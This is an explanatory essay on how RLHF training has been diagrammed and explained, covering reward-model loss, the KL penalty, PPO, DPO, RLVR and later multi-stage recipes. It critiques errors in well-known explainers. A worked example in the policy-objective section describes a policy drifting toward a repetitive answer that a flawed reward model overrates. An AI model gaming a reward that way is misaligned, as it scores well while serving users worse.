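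Three weeks later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the four columns equal standing in *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023), a talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May 2023. The central slide is a grid with columns for pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, and rows for the dataset, algorithm, model and notes. The notes include rough training requirements of months on thousands of GPUs for pretraining and days on up to a hundred for each later stage. The slide appears six times in the deck as Karpathy moves from one stage to the next.

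Karpathy labels his arrows, and two of the labels read "init from", meaning that one model starts with the parameters of another. According to the label at the last column, the policy starts from the fine-tuned model and uses the reward model. An unlabelled arrow between two boxes could mean either that one model starts from the other or that it uses the other.

He also draws what happens inside two of the columns. For the reward model, he shows three answers to one prompt as rows of coloured cells, blue for the prompt and yellow for the answer, with a green cell at the end of each row. The model's score comes from the green cell alone. The scores in his example are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.5, and the loss depends on whether their order matches the labelers' ranking. For reinforcement learning, he uses the same grid but trains only the yellow cells. Tokens in a good answer become more likely, tokens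 in a passable one slightly more likely, and tokens in a bad one less likely. Every token in an answer shares its score, which is the simplest way for one score at the end to change many separate words.

*chatGPT*, a chapter of an online course text from Stuttgart Media University, has another version of the diagram, in which collecting rated texts is step 2 and the reward model moves to step 3.

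| Version | Date | Stages, in order | Treatment of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Comparisons; reward model; PPO | Pretraining and SFT come before step 1 |
| OpenAI, for InstructGPT and ChatGPT | 2022 | SFT; reward model, with comparisons; PPO | Pretraining comes before step 1 |
| AssemblyAI | December 2022 | SFT; reward model; PPO | Same as OpenAI's |
| Hugging Face | December 2022 | Pretraining; reward model; reinforcement learning | SFT is optional |
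| Huyen | May 2023 | Pretraining; SFT; RLHF | The reward model is part of RLHF |
| Karpathy | May 2023 | Pretraining; SFT; reward model; reinforcement learning | Each has its own column |

The disagreement is mostly harmless, because all these writers describe roughly the same work. But "step 2" means the reward model in four of the rows and supervised fine-tuning in the other two. How writers count the steps also affects what "RLHF" covers. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI used the name for a procedure that included supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations, while Huyen used it only for the steps after that. A claim that RLHF improved a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense the writer meant, since supervised fine-tuning is the baseline for comparison in Huyen's sense but part of RLHF in OpenAI's.

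### How a cartoon monster became a training diagram

Huyen followed her figure with a cartoon and said the two looked very similar if readers squinted. The cartoon shows a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. Lovecraft's shoggoths are shapeless masses covered in temporary eyes, and they rebel against the beings that created them as servants. *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a bonus lecture for Lambert's course on post-training, traces how the monster came to stand for a language model.

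In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew two shoggoths as a joke. A bare shoggoth represented GPT-3, and the same creature holding up a tiny smiley-face mask on one tentacle represented GPT-3 after RLHF. The drawing showed only the before and after, with no stages in between.

On 5 February 2023, another user, anthrupad, added the stages. The huge body is labelled "unsupervised learning", meaning pretraining. A small human face growing out of it represents supervised fine-tuning, and a smiley face on the end of that, with the words "cherry on top", represents RLHF. The phrase recalls the AI researcher Yann LeCun's earlier comparison of unsupervised learning to a cake, supervised learning to its icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. The policy researcher Helen Toner used the cartoon in March to explain training to a policy audience,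 and Huyen used it in May.

The pairing works because anthrupad's labels match Huyen's three phases. She described the pretrained model as an untamed monster trained on clickbait, propaganda and conspiracy theories. In her account, fine-tuning on better data made it "somewhat socially acceptable", and RLHF made it suitable for customers by giving it the smiley face.

The cartoon shows the relative scale of the training stages better than OpenAI's diagram does. Pretraining took nearly all of the computing power and data for InstructGPT, and the cartoon's small face on a vast body represents that fairly. OpenAI's diagram leaves out pretraining, and its three columns are about the same width. The cartoon, however, omits the labelers, comparisons and reward model, so it shows the order of the stages but not how any of them works.

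Unlike the technical diagrams, the cartoon also suggests that a real, alien character lives behind the mask. Lambert recounts a March 2023 dispute about this on the forum LessWrong. A user, Robert_AIZI, asked whether anyone had evidence of a real identity inside a language model, or whether it could be "just a pile of masks". The writer Gwern replied that masks do not compute, so something beneath them must. Both can be right, because a network can compute without having a character of its own. Huyen used the cartoon only to illustrate her three phases and took no position on this.

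### The errors in Hugging Face's figure

Hugging Face drew a separate figure for each of its three steps, and the third became familiar to many readers. In it, the prompt "A dog is..." goes to two language models. The initial model continues it with "a furry mammal", and the model in training continues it with "man's best friend". The reward model scores the second text, comparing the two models gives the KL penalty, and the sum of the score and the penalty is used to update the model in training.

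Unlike OpenAI's diagrams, this figure includes the reference model and the KL penalty, but it shows the penalty wrongly. Hugging Face now notes under the figure that it "makes it look like both models generate different responses". During training, only the policy generates a response. In this example, the policy produces "man's best friend", and the reference model then calculates the probability of those same words, without generating the text about the furry mammal.

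The penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the original model give to the same text, because comparing a separate text from each could show a large difference where there is none. Suppose the policy has not changed since training began. The two models are then identical, so the penalty should be zero. Yet each picks its words partly at random, so one may write about a furry mammal and the other about man's best friend. Even then, both models would give the same probabilities to any one text.

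Hugging Face does not explain what error Igor Kotenkov found in the penalty. It may well have been this one, since the note corrects the same part of the picture. The correction is also incomplete, because Hugging Face still writes in the text that developers estimate the penalty by "sampling from both distributions", the misunderstanding the note is meant to prevent. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, in the course for the RLHF Book, shows the correct procedure in a few lines of code: the policy generates tokens, both models score them, and the program subtracts one set of log-probabilities from the other.

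Lambert corrected the figure three years later. In an *RLHF Book status update* dated 2 January, evidently 2026, he wrote that he had fixed a diagram readers might recognise from his first Hugging Face post because "it had a bunch of minor errors". He did not list them. If they included the two generated texts, "minor" is an understatement, because a programmer who followed the diagram would have implemented the penalty incorrectly.

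*Lecture 10* contains a figure of the training pipeline that is probably the redrawn one. Its caption describes a policy that learns from the reward model while a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. The old figure called the policy the "tuned" language model and the reference model the "initial" one, and Hugging Face's text described the penalty as a guard against drifting from the "initial pretrained model". "Reference model" is more accurate because it describes the frozen copy's job, whether or not the copy has been fine-tuned. In InstructGPT it had been, which was easy to miss in Hugging Face's count of the steps because fine-tuning was optional there.

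### What a row of boxes implies

OpenAI's diagram sets out the steps in a row of columns, so someone who sees only the diagram will reasonably conclude that a company trains a supervised model, then a reward model, then the finished chatbot, and stops. But OpenAI wrote beside the ChatGPT diagram that it had performed several iterations, and Ouyang and colleagues and AssemblyAI also mention repetition in their text. Hugging Face calls repetition optional and adds that collecting new rankings requires a chatbot with an engaged group of users. Anyone who copies only the diagram onto a slide omits these details. The 2017 diagram could not have given the same impression, even on its own, because it shows training as a loop.

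The row also makes the reward model look finished. In OpenAI's third column, it takes in a story and outputs a reward, and nothing leads to it from a person. This is accurate for one round of training, because the reward model stays fixed during that round. But the labelers in the second column ranked an earlier model's outputs, and as the policy changes, it can write text unlike any of them. In the 2017 loop, people kept comparing the agent's latest behaviour, and the reward predictor kept learning from their comparisons. An arrow from the third column back to the second would have shown this repeated feedback in the 2022 diagram.

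Finally, OpenAI's three-panel diagrams from 2020 and 2022 leave out the penalty that limits the damage from a faulty score. Stiennon and colleagues explain in the text of the 2020 paper that they included it in the reward to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had learned from. The second reason implies that the reward model cannot be trusted on every summary. A student who saw only the diagrams would have no reason to suspect that raising the score could make the answers worse.

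### Which version spread most widely

Nobody seems to have counted how often people reproduced each picture, so the best evidence is how often one writer's work appears in another's. By that measure, OpenAI's diagram was reused most. The company published it in the InstructGPT announcement, in the paper and in the ChatGPT announcement, which was the only official account of a very famous product. AssemblyAI organised its article around the same three steps. Huyen reprinted OpenAI's figure alongside her own. Ramakrishnan's moon-landing example almost certainly comes from the paper's figure.

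The shoggoth cartoon may have reached more people. Lambert reports that a version Elon Musk posted in February 2023 had about 72,000 likes before he deleted it, and the *New York Times* published an article about the cartoon that May. But a like is weak evidence that someone learned the stages of training, and some versions didn't label those stages. The only labels on TetraspaceWest's original are the names of the two models.

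Hugging Face's diagram was also well known, since Lambert could expect readers to recognise it three years later. Its numbering of the steps was less successful, and even Lambert uses a different one in his textbook. He lists the three steps of RLHF as training a model that can follow instructions, training a reward model on preference data, and optimising the first model against the second. He calls this the "canonical" recipe and credits it to InstructGPT. Pretraining, which was step 1 in Hugging Face's December 2022 diagram, now comes before these three steps.

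## What mathematics lies behind the boxes, and which posts gave it?

Two formulas describe most of what happens inside the boxes of these diagrams. The first is the loss used to train the reward model on people's comparisons. The second is the policy's objective, which combines the reward model's score with the KL penalty and is usually optimised with PPO. Huyen printed both formulas. Hugging Face gave the penalised reward but described how the reward model is trained only in words.

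### From a comparison to a loss

The loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. With strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger competitor wins three times in four. In RLHF, the competitors are two answers to the same prompt, and an answer wins if a person prefers it.

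A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the reward model's score stands for the logarithm of a strength. Write s_w for the score of the preferred answer (the winner) and s_l for the score of the rejected one (the loser). The predicted probability of the choice that the person made is then

P = exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_w) gives

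P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_w − s_l))) = σ(s_w − s_l)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Christiano and colleagues used this formula in 2017, adding up the predicted rewards over a video clip to get the clip's score.

Training should make the choices that people made as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Training programs usually minimise a quantity instead of maximising one, so the sign changes too. The loss for one comparison is

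loss = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

Suppose the labeler preferred the pizza recipe to the essay on Naples, and the reward model gives the recipe a score of 2 and the essay a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the recipe is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. Training pushes the recipe's score up and the essay's score down in both cases, but the push is 2.7 times as strong when the essay has the higher score.

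Adding 100 to both scores would leave the gap at 1 and the loss at 0.313, so a single score has no absolute meaning. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Raising the score of every pizza answer by 100 and leaving the poems' scores alone would not change the loss. OpenAI chose a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with summaries written by Reddit users.

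A gap of 1 between two scores predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) equates one point of reward with about 174 Elo points. The paper also compares the predicted percentages with people's actual choices, using answers like those in the training data. The predictions were very accurate for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly too close to 50% for models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

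The gaps can be read as odds only because the logarithm is taken before the averaging. A slide in one of Lambert's lectures started from the probability of one choice and took the logarithm at the end, which is valid for a single comparison but not for a dataset. Lambert's *Q&A 2*, a later session of the same course, corrects the slide. Suppose 73 out of 100 labelers prefer one answer to another. Maximising the average probability of their choices would make the gap as large as possible, as if everyone agreed. Maximising the average logarithm of those probabilities gives a gap of 0.99, which predicts 73%.

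The basic formula does not account for careless mistakes. If a labeler clicks the wrong answer when the reward model scores the right one 10 points higher, the loss is 10, as much as the total from about 30 correct choices with a gap of 1 point. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the loss for any comparison below about 3. The loss formulas in OpenAI's papers on summaries and InstructGPT do not include this assumption.

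Ouyang and colleagues made a different change, because their labelers ranked several answers at once. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. So they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaged their losses. This gave every prompt equal weight and saved computation, since the model read each answer only once.

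### The policy's objective

Once the reward model is ready, training looks for a policy that scores well without moving too far from the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

averaged over many prompts and over the answers that the policy writes. Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The number β sets the price of drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook from August 2026, still teaches the same objective.

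The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Programs usually subtract each term at its token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

The table illustrates the trade-off with three invented answers. It gives the net reward of each for β = 0.1 and for β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

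| Answer | Reward | Log-ratio | Net at β = 0.1 | Net at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| C | 9 | 40 | 5 | 8.2 |

A log-ratio of 40 means that the policy gives the answer about 200 million billion times the probability that the reference model does. In a 200-token answer, this requires an average increase of only 22% in each token's probability.

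At β = 0.1, answer A scores higher than answer B, because B's extra 1.5 points of reward are less than its extra 3 points of penalty. The two are level at β = 0.05, and B scores higher at β = 0.02. The choice of β therefore affects which answers the policy learns to prefer, even when the reward model stays the same.

Answer C wins at both settings. Suppose it is a repetitive text that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing similar. C's penalty is the same as B's, because the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities and not on the answer's content. The penalty limits drift but does not measure quality, so a large enough error in the score will outweigh it.

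Lambert's textbook derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. It also cancels any constant added to all the scores for that prompt, so their arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the probabilities. At β = 0.1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000 relative to the other answers. Under this ideal policy, all answers have the same net reward. C's net reward is 5 and A's is 2, so further training would make C even more likely, until its log-ratio was 60 higher than A's. Training runs usually stop well short of that, so both the penalty and the amount of training limit drift.

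The log-ratio of a single answer can be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus, but its average over the policy's own answers, the KL divergence, is never negative. The divergence is also asymmetric. Lambert explains that it is large when the policy often writes text that is improbable under the reference model. It increases only slightly when the policy stops writing text that the reference model would have written. If the reference model answers half of all questions formally and half casually, and the policy drops the casual style, the divergence is only 0.69. At β = 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.07 points, so the policy can lose considerable variety despite the penalty.

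OpenAI added one more term for InstructGPT because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public language tests, such as answering questions about a passage. The term rewarded the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, and a coefficient, γ = 27.8, set its strength. OpenAI used eight such texts for every answer the policy wrote.

### How PPO pursues the objective

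For each token in a scored answer, PPO estimates an advantage, A, which is how far the result exceeded the prediction of a separate network called the value function. It also calculates ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Increasing ρA makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, but it could change their probabilities far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) therefore maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. OpenAI set ε to 0.2 for InstructGPT. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, the update gains nothing by raising it above 0.36, and with a negative advantage it gains nothing by lowering it below 0.24. In tests on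 seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, the clipped method scored 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39. Each new batch resets the range around the token's current probability, so ten successive increases of 20% could still make a token about six times as likely.

A TechTalks reader asked how one reward for a 16-token sentence reaches each token. The value function also helps answer this. OpenAI applied no discount for delay, so the final score counts towards every token. The value function's prediction changes as the answer grows, and the program uses these changes to estimate which tokens improved the expected result.

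The KL penalty has to enter PPO as part of the reward. If a programmer instead put the log-ratio directly into the loss and differentiated it for each sampled answer, the penalty would do nothing on average. Each update would push down the probability of the sampled answer, but the probabilities must still add up to one, so the pushes would cancel out. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several open-source projects and papers differentiated an estimate of the KL divergence in this way, and that the result is generally wrong.

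### What Huyen and Hugging Face printed

The two posts covered different parts of this mathematics:

| Part | InstructGPT paper | Hugging Face | Huyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model loss | Formula | Missing | Formula and graph |
| Penalised reward | Formula | Formula | Formula |
| Pretraining term | Formula | Brief mention | Formula |
| PPO | Citation and settings | Short description | Name and date |

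Huyen's account is the more complete. She works through the loss for a single comparison before averaging, and plots the loss against the score gap. She also rewrites OpenAI's combined objective as two, one for prompts and one for pretraining text, which makes it easier to see that the reward model never scores the pretraining text. But she does not derive the loss, so readers do not learn that the gap between two scores represents the odds of a preference.

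Her prose is also less accurate than her formula. She writes that InstructGPT's objective is to maximise the difference between the winning and losing scores. A model could increase that difference without limit by scaling up all its scores. Under the actual loss, widening a correct gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.01, while changing a gap from -1 to 1 lowers it by 1.

The Hugging Face post is clearer than Huyen's about where the penalty goes, because it describes the penalised score as the final reward that the update rule receives. A programmer who followed that sentence would not mistakenly differentiate the penalty directly. The post's description of PPO is brief but sound, except that it loosely refers to "constraints on the gradient" when PPO clips probability ratios.

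The missing loss is a larger gap. Hugging Face writes that people can compare texts from two models, that an Elo system can use these comparisons to rank the models and outputs, and that the rankings are "normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". A reader would probably conclude that developers score every answer first and then train the reward model to reproduce the scores. OpenAI trained the reward model directly on the pairs, so no answer had a score until the model produced one.

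Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss use the same formula, so the comparison is reasonable, but an Elo rating needs many games per player. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess has far fewer players than games, whereas in RLHF the number of answers is similar to the number of comparisons. An InstructGPT answer appeared in three to eight pairs, all from one labeler's ranking. If it won all of them, the Bradley–Terry model alone would give it infinite strength. The reward model avoids this by calculating the score from the text, so a comparison between two pizza recipes also affects its scores for other recipes.

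Anthropic did use Elo ratings, but to compare whole models. Its crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies, so each model took part in many contests. Hugging Face may have combined this evaluation method with reward model training.

### Details that differ from the InstructGPT paper

The pretraining gradients that OpenAI mixed in came from GPT-3's original training data, not "from the human annotation set", as Hugging Face says. This error obscures the purpose of the pretraining term, which was to preserve abilities that the model had learned before anyone collected human feedback. Hugging Face also lists the term among additions to the reward function, although it is a separate part of the objective.

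Huyen seems to have included 17,887 validation prompts in her count of 50,000. Excluding them lowers her estimate of the number of comparisons to between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million. OpenAI also dropped ties, so the true number is somewhat lower than a count from the rankings alone. The number of prompts is a better measure of the data because pairs from the same ranking overlap so much.

Like Hugging Face, Huyen expects the reward model to be large. She thinks it should be at least as powerful as the language model whose answers it scores. OpenAI's had only 6 billion parameters, even for its largest policy. Ouyang and colleagues report that larger reward models could predict preferences better, but their training was less stable and they greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller ones led to equally good policies. This shows that the reward model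 doesn't have to be as powerful as the language model, though a smaller one may not always be enough.

Her related claim, that a reward model works best if it starts from the supervised model, does not fit InstructGPT either. The final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. OpenAI got similar results when it started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model.

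The most instructive slip concerns agreement between labelers. Huyen reports it as about 73% and explains that if ten people rank two responses, seven of them will give the same ranking. But the 73% is the chance that two labelers agree with each other, not the share of labelers on the majority side. If a share p prefers the more popular answer, two people chosen at random agree when both prefer it or both reject it, so

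agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If people split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers, two of them will agree only 58% of the time. For 73% agreement, the split has to be about 84 to 16, assuming it is the same for every pair of answers. A reward model that predicted this split correctly would score the two answers about 1.65 apart.

Some real pairs are much easier to judge than others. In the most extreme case, labelers would be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Agreement would still be 73%, and the average majority would also be 73%, close to Huyen's figure, although no pair would split seven to three. The average majority must therefore lie between 73% and 84%.

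This range affects how to judge InstructGPT's reward model, which predicted the choices of familiar labelers about 72% of the time. Without information about which labeler is choosing, a model can do no better than always pick the majority's answer, so its accuracy is limited to the average size of the majority. The reward model would have been almost at that limit if the average were 73%, but about 12 percentage points below it if the average were 84%.

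## How well does the three-step diagram describe how models are trained?

The three-step diagram describes InstructGPT well, since OpenAI drew it for that model. It fits ChatGPT and the other chatbots of 2022 and 2023 less well, because their developers repeated the later steps several times with new comparisons. Developers in 2026 still use parts of the sequence, but they run many more stages, and for some tasks they have replaced the reward model.

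### ChatGPT's unpublished recipe

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the diagram against ChatGPT's training, because the company never published the full method. Bloggers reasonably inferred it from the InstructGPT paper, but this left out any changes OpenAI made in the nine months between the paper and ChatGPT's release.

The largest difference was probably how often the steps were repeated. InstructGPT was trained in close to a single pass through them, whereas OpenAI reported several iterations for ChatGPT but did not say how many there were or what changed between them.

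Hugging Face's post treated repeating the steps as optional, gave Anthropic's work as its example, and called the interaction between a changing policy and a changing reward model an open research question. The post understated how common repetition was. OpenAI's papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022, all in the post's own reading list, had each described some form of it. Anthropic had used paid crowdworkers, so repetition did not require a chatbot with engaged users, although the post suggested it did.

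AssemblyAI's post treated repeating steps as routine, in wording taken almost directly from the InstructGPT paper. It therefore gave the better description of how companies worked, but neither post explained why a developer would need to repeat any steps.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022) reported that the company's reward models were least reliable for the highest-scoring answers, probably because the training data contained few of them. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those answers.

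Anthropic's remedy was to train the best policy it could, have crowdworkers compare that policy's answers, and add the new comparisons to the old ones. It then trained new reward models on all the data and new policies against those reward models. It repeated this roughly once a week, training each new model afresh instead of continuing with the last one. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, Anthropic also gave the crowdworkers several versions at once to keep the data varied.

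Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed dataset, but it had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled experiment. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of early models' answers. The other learned from the same number, divided equally between answers from early models, answers that a reward model had scored highest out of several, and answers from the weekly rounds' policies. With the same settings for both, crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment shows that comparisons of better answers are more useful for training than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the second dataset came from answers selected using the reward model.

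The comparisons also became harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of pairs from the weekly rounds, where both answers were usually good.

Anthropic also skipped the diagram's first step, supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Its paper lists three essential steps: collecting feedback, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. These match the three panels of OpenAI's 2020 figure rather than the three columns of the 2022 one.

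### Llama 2 in five versions

Meta described its procedure for Llama 2 in much more detail than OpenAI had given for ChatGPT. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, which suggested that the annotators' time was better spent comparing answers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models to write the answers because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text unlike its training data.

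Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF, using only rejection sampling for the first four. In rejection sampling, the model learns to imitate the answer that the reward model picked. The method therefore combines the training technique in the diagram's first column with the reward model in its second, and it does not need PPO. Meta added PPO only for the fifth version, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. The course slides *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarise every round as rejection sampling followed by PPO, which makes the procedure look more regular than it was.

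Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated its own answers for rejection sampling. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers. Meta also used two reward models. The safety model supplied the reward for prompts that Meta had marked as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness model supplied it for everything else.

Repeating the steps also caused a problem. The third version was trained only on the second version's answers, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta largely fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions. The diagram doesn't show that a later round of training can undo gains from an earlier one.

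### Training without a learned reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the May 2023 method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, needs no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), so a policy's probabilities already imply a score for every answer. The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the usual reward-model loss gives

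loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

At the start, the two models are identical, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the pizza recipe to the essay on Naples is 50%. If training raises the recipe's log-probability by 5 and lowers the essay's by 5, the gap of 10 is multiplied by β = 0.1 to give 1, and the prediction rises to 73%. The developer still needs comparisons, but the policy does not have to generate text during training.

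Lambert recalls that DPO produced no influential models until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, both of which he worked on, then made it the usual method for open models.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the trial and error but replaces the reward model with a checker, a program that tests whether an answer is right. Slides from Calvin University list three common kinds: comparing the result of a calculation, running a test suite on code, and confirming that a model called the right software tool with the right inputs. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a sum and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average is 0.25. The update makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the other six less likely. In 2022, OpenAI listed the lack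 of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as a reason for ChatGPT's false answers. A checker provides one, but only for questions with checkable answers. For example, no program can test whether a pizza recipe is pleasant to read. A simple checker also gives a correct five-line solution the same reward as a correct 500-line one.

DPO keeps the comparisons in the diagram's second column and drops the reinforcement learning in the third, while RLVR does the opposite.

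### Tülu 3 and the growth of the data

Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. It therefore also had three steps, though only the first matches OpenAI's. Lambert gives rounded data sizes for the Tülu 3 recipe and for the one that InstructGPT established:

| Recipe | Demonstrations | Preference data | Reinforcement learning |
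|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, rounded | 10,000 | 100,000 prompts with comparisons | 100,000 prompts |
| InstructGPT, from the paper | 13,000 | 33,000 prompts with rankings | 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3, rounded | 1 million | 1 million pairs | 10,000 prompts |

The rounded InstructGPT figures for the second and third steps are about three times the actual figures, which Lambert gives beside them. The rounded figures are better read as typical quantities for that period than as a description of one model.

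The number of demonstrations grew most, by a factor of nearly 80. Tülu 3's demonstrations were mainly synthetic, with answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The first column of OpenAI's diagram, in which a labeler writes an answer by hand, therefore shows the step that has changed most in practice.

The preference data grew less than the table suggests, because the table counts rankings for InstructGPT and pairs for Tülu 3. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, so Tülu 3's million pairs may not have been an increase. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so a million pairs from more prompts would contain more information.

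Reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 used fewer prompts than before, and Lambert describes it as a small run to improve core skills such as mathematics. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of the amount of training, because a policy can attempt each problem many times.

Larger developers did not settle on a single pass through three stages. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds in 2024, each with a new reward model, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. As Lambert and Timbers put it, the reward model "only filters". It selected answers for the model to imitate, and training involved no reinforcement learning. AssemblyAI's statement that supervised fine-tuning happens only once was true of InstructGPT but not of Llama 3.

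### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model without any supervised fine-tuning. It then used R1-Zero's output to start the main recipe, which Lambert divides into four stages:

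1. DeepSeek filtered more than 100,000 samples of R1-Zero's reasoning and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. It trained the model with verifiable rewards on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving.
3. It had this model write many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with checkers for the reasoning problems and reward models trained on preferences for general requests.

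R1's training therefore alternated between imitation and reinforcement. Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step, transfers a person's skill to the model in OpenAI's diagram, but in R1's third stage it mostly preserved what the model had learned by trial and error and extended it to a wider range of requests.

The stages after pretraining also seem to matter more for R1 than for InstructGPT. They used about 2% of the computing power for InstructGPT. Lambert estimates about 5% for R1, with 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model, and he expects the share to keep growing. Even for R1, a diagram that leaves out pretraining omits most of the computation.

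### Many teachers and one student

By 2026, several developers were training a set of specialist models and then combining them. Lambert and Timbers trace the method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model, then trained separate copies of it to specialize in particular subjects, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Finally, it used these specialists as teachers to train one student model in all their skills.

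In the last stage, the student writes an answer to, for example, a programming problem, and the programming teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising the KL divergence between them. RLHF uses KL divergence as a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, whereas in MOPD reducing it is the goal, because the teacher is better at the task.

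Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons for this arrangement. Training one model on mathematics, code and long computer tasks together eventually improves one skill at the expense of another, and separate teams can train specialists at the same time. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers, and Lambert counts nine for Kimi K3. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the slides give about six teachers, but the book says Xiaomi did not report the number.

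Other recipes of the same year were quite different. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with three specialist runs of reinforcement learning, merged the results with supervised fine-tuning, and then did one more run of reinforcement learning. GLM-5 was trained on reasoning, then computer tasks, then general requests. No single diagram would cover all of these. Lambert writes that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their makers have still not published full recipes, so an explainer written today would have to infer the details from other companies' models.

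### Where learned reward models remain

The last stage of R1's training is the clearest recent example of the use of a learned reward model. DeepSeek used checkers wherever it could and preference reward models for the general requests that no checker could grade. This fits the original purpose of RLHF, which was to train models on goals that nobody could write down as a rule.

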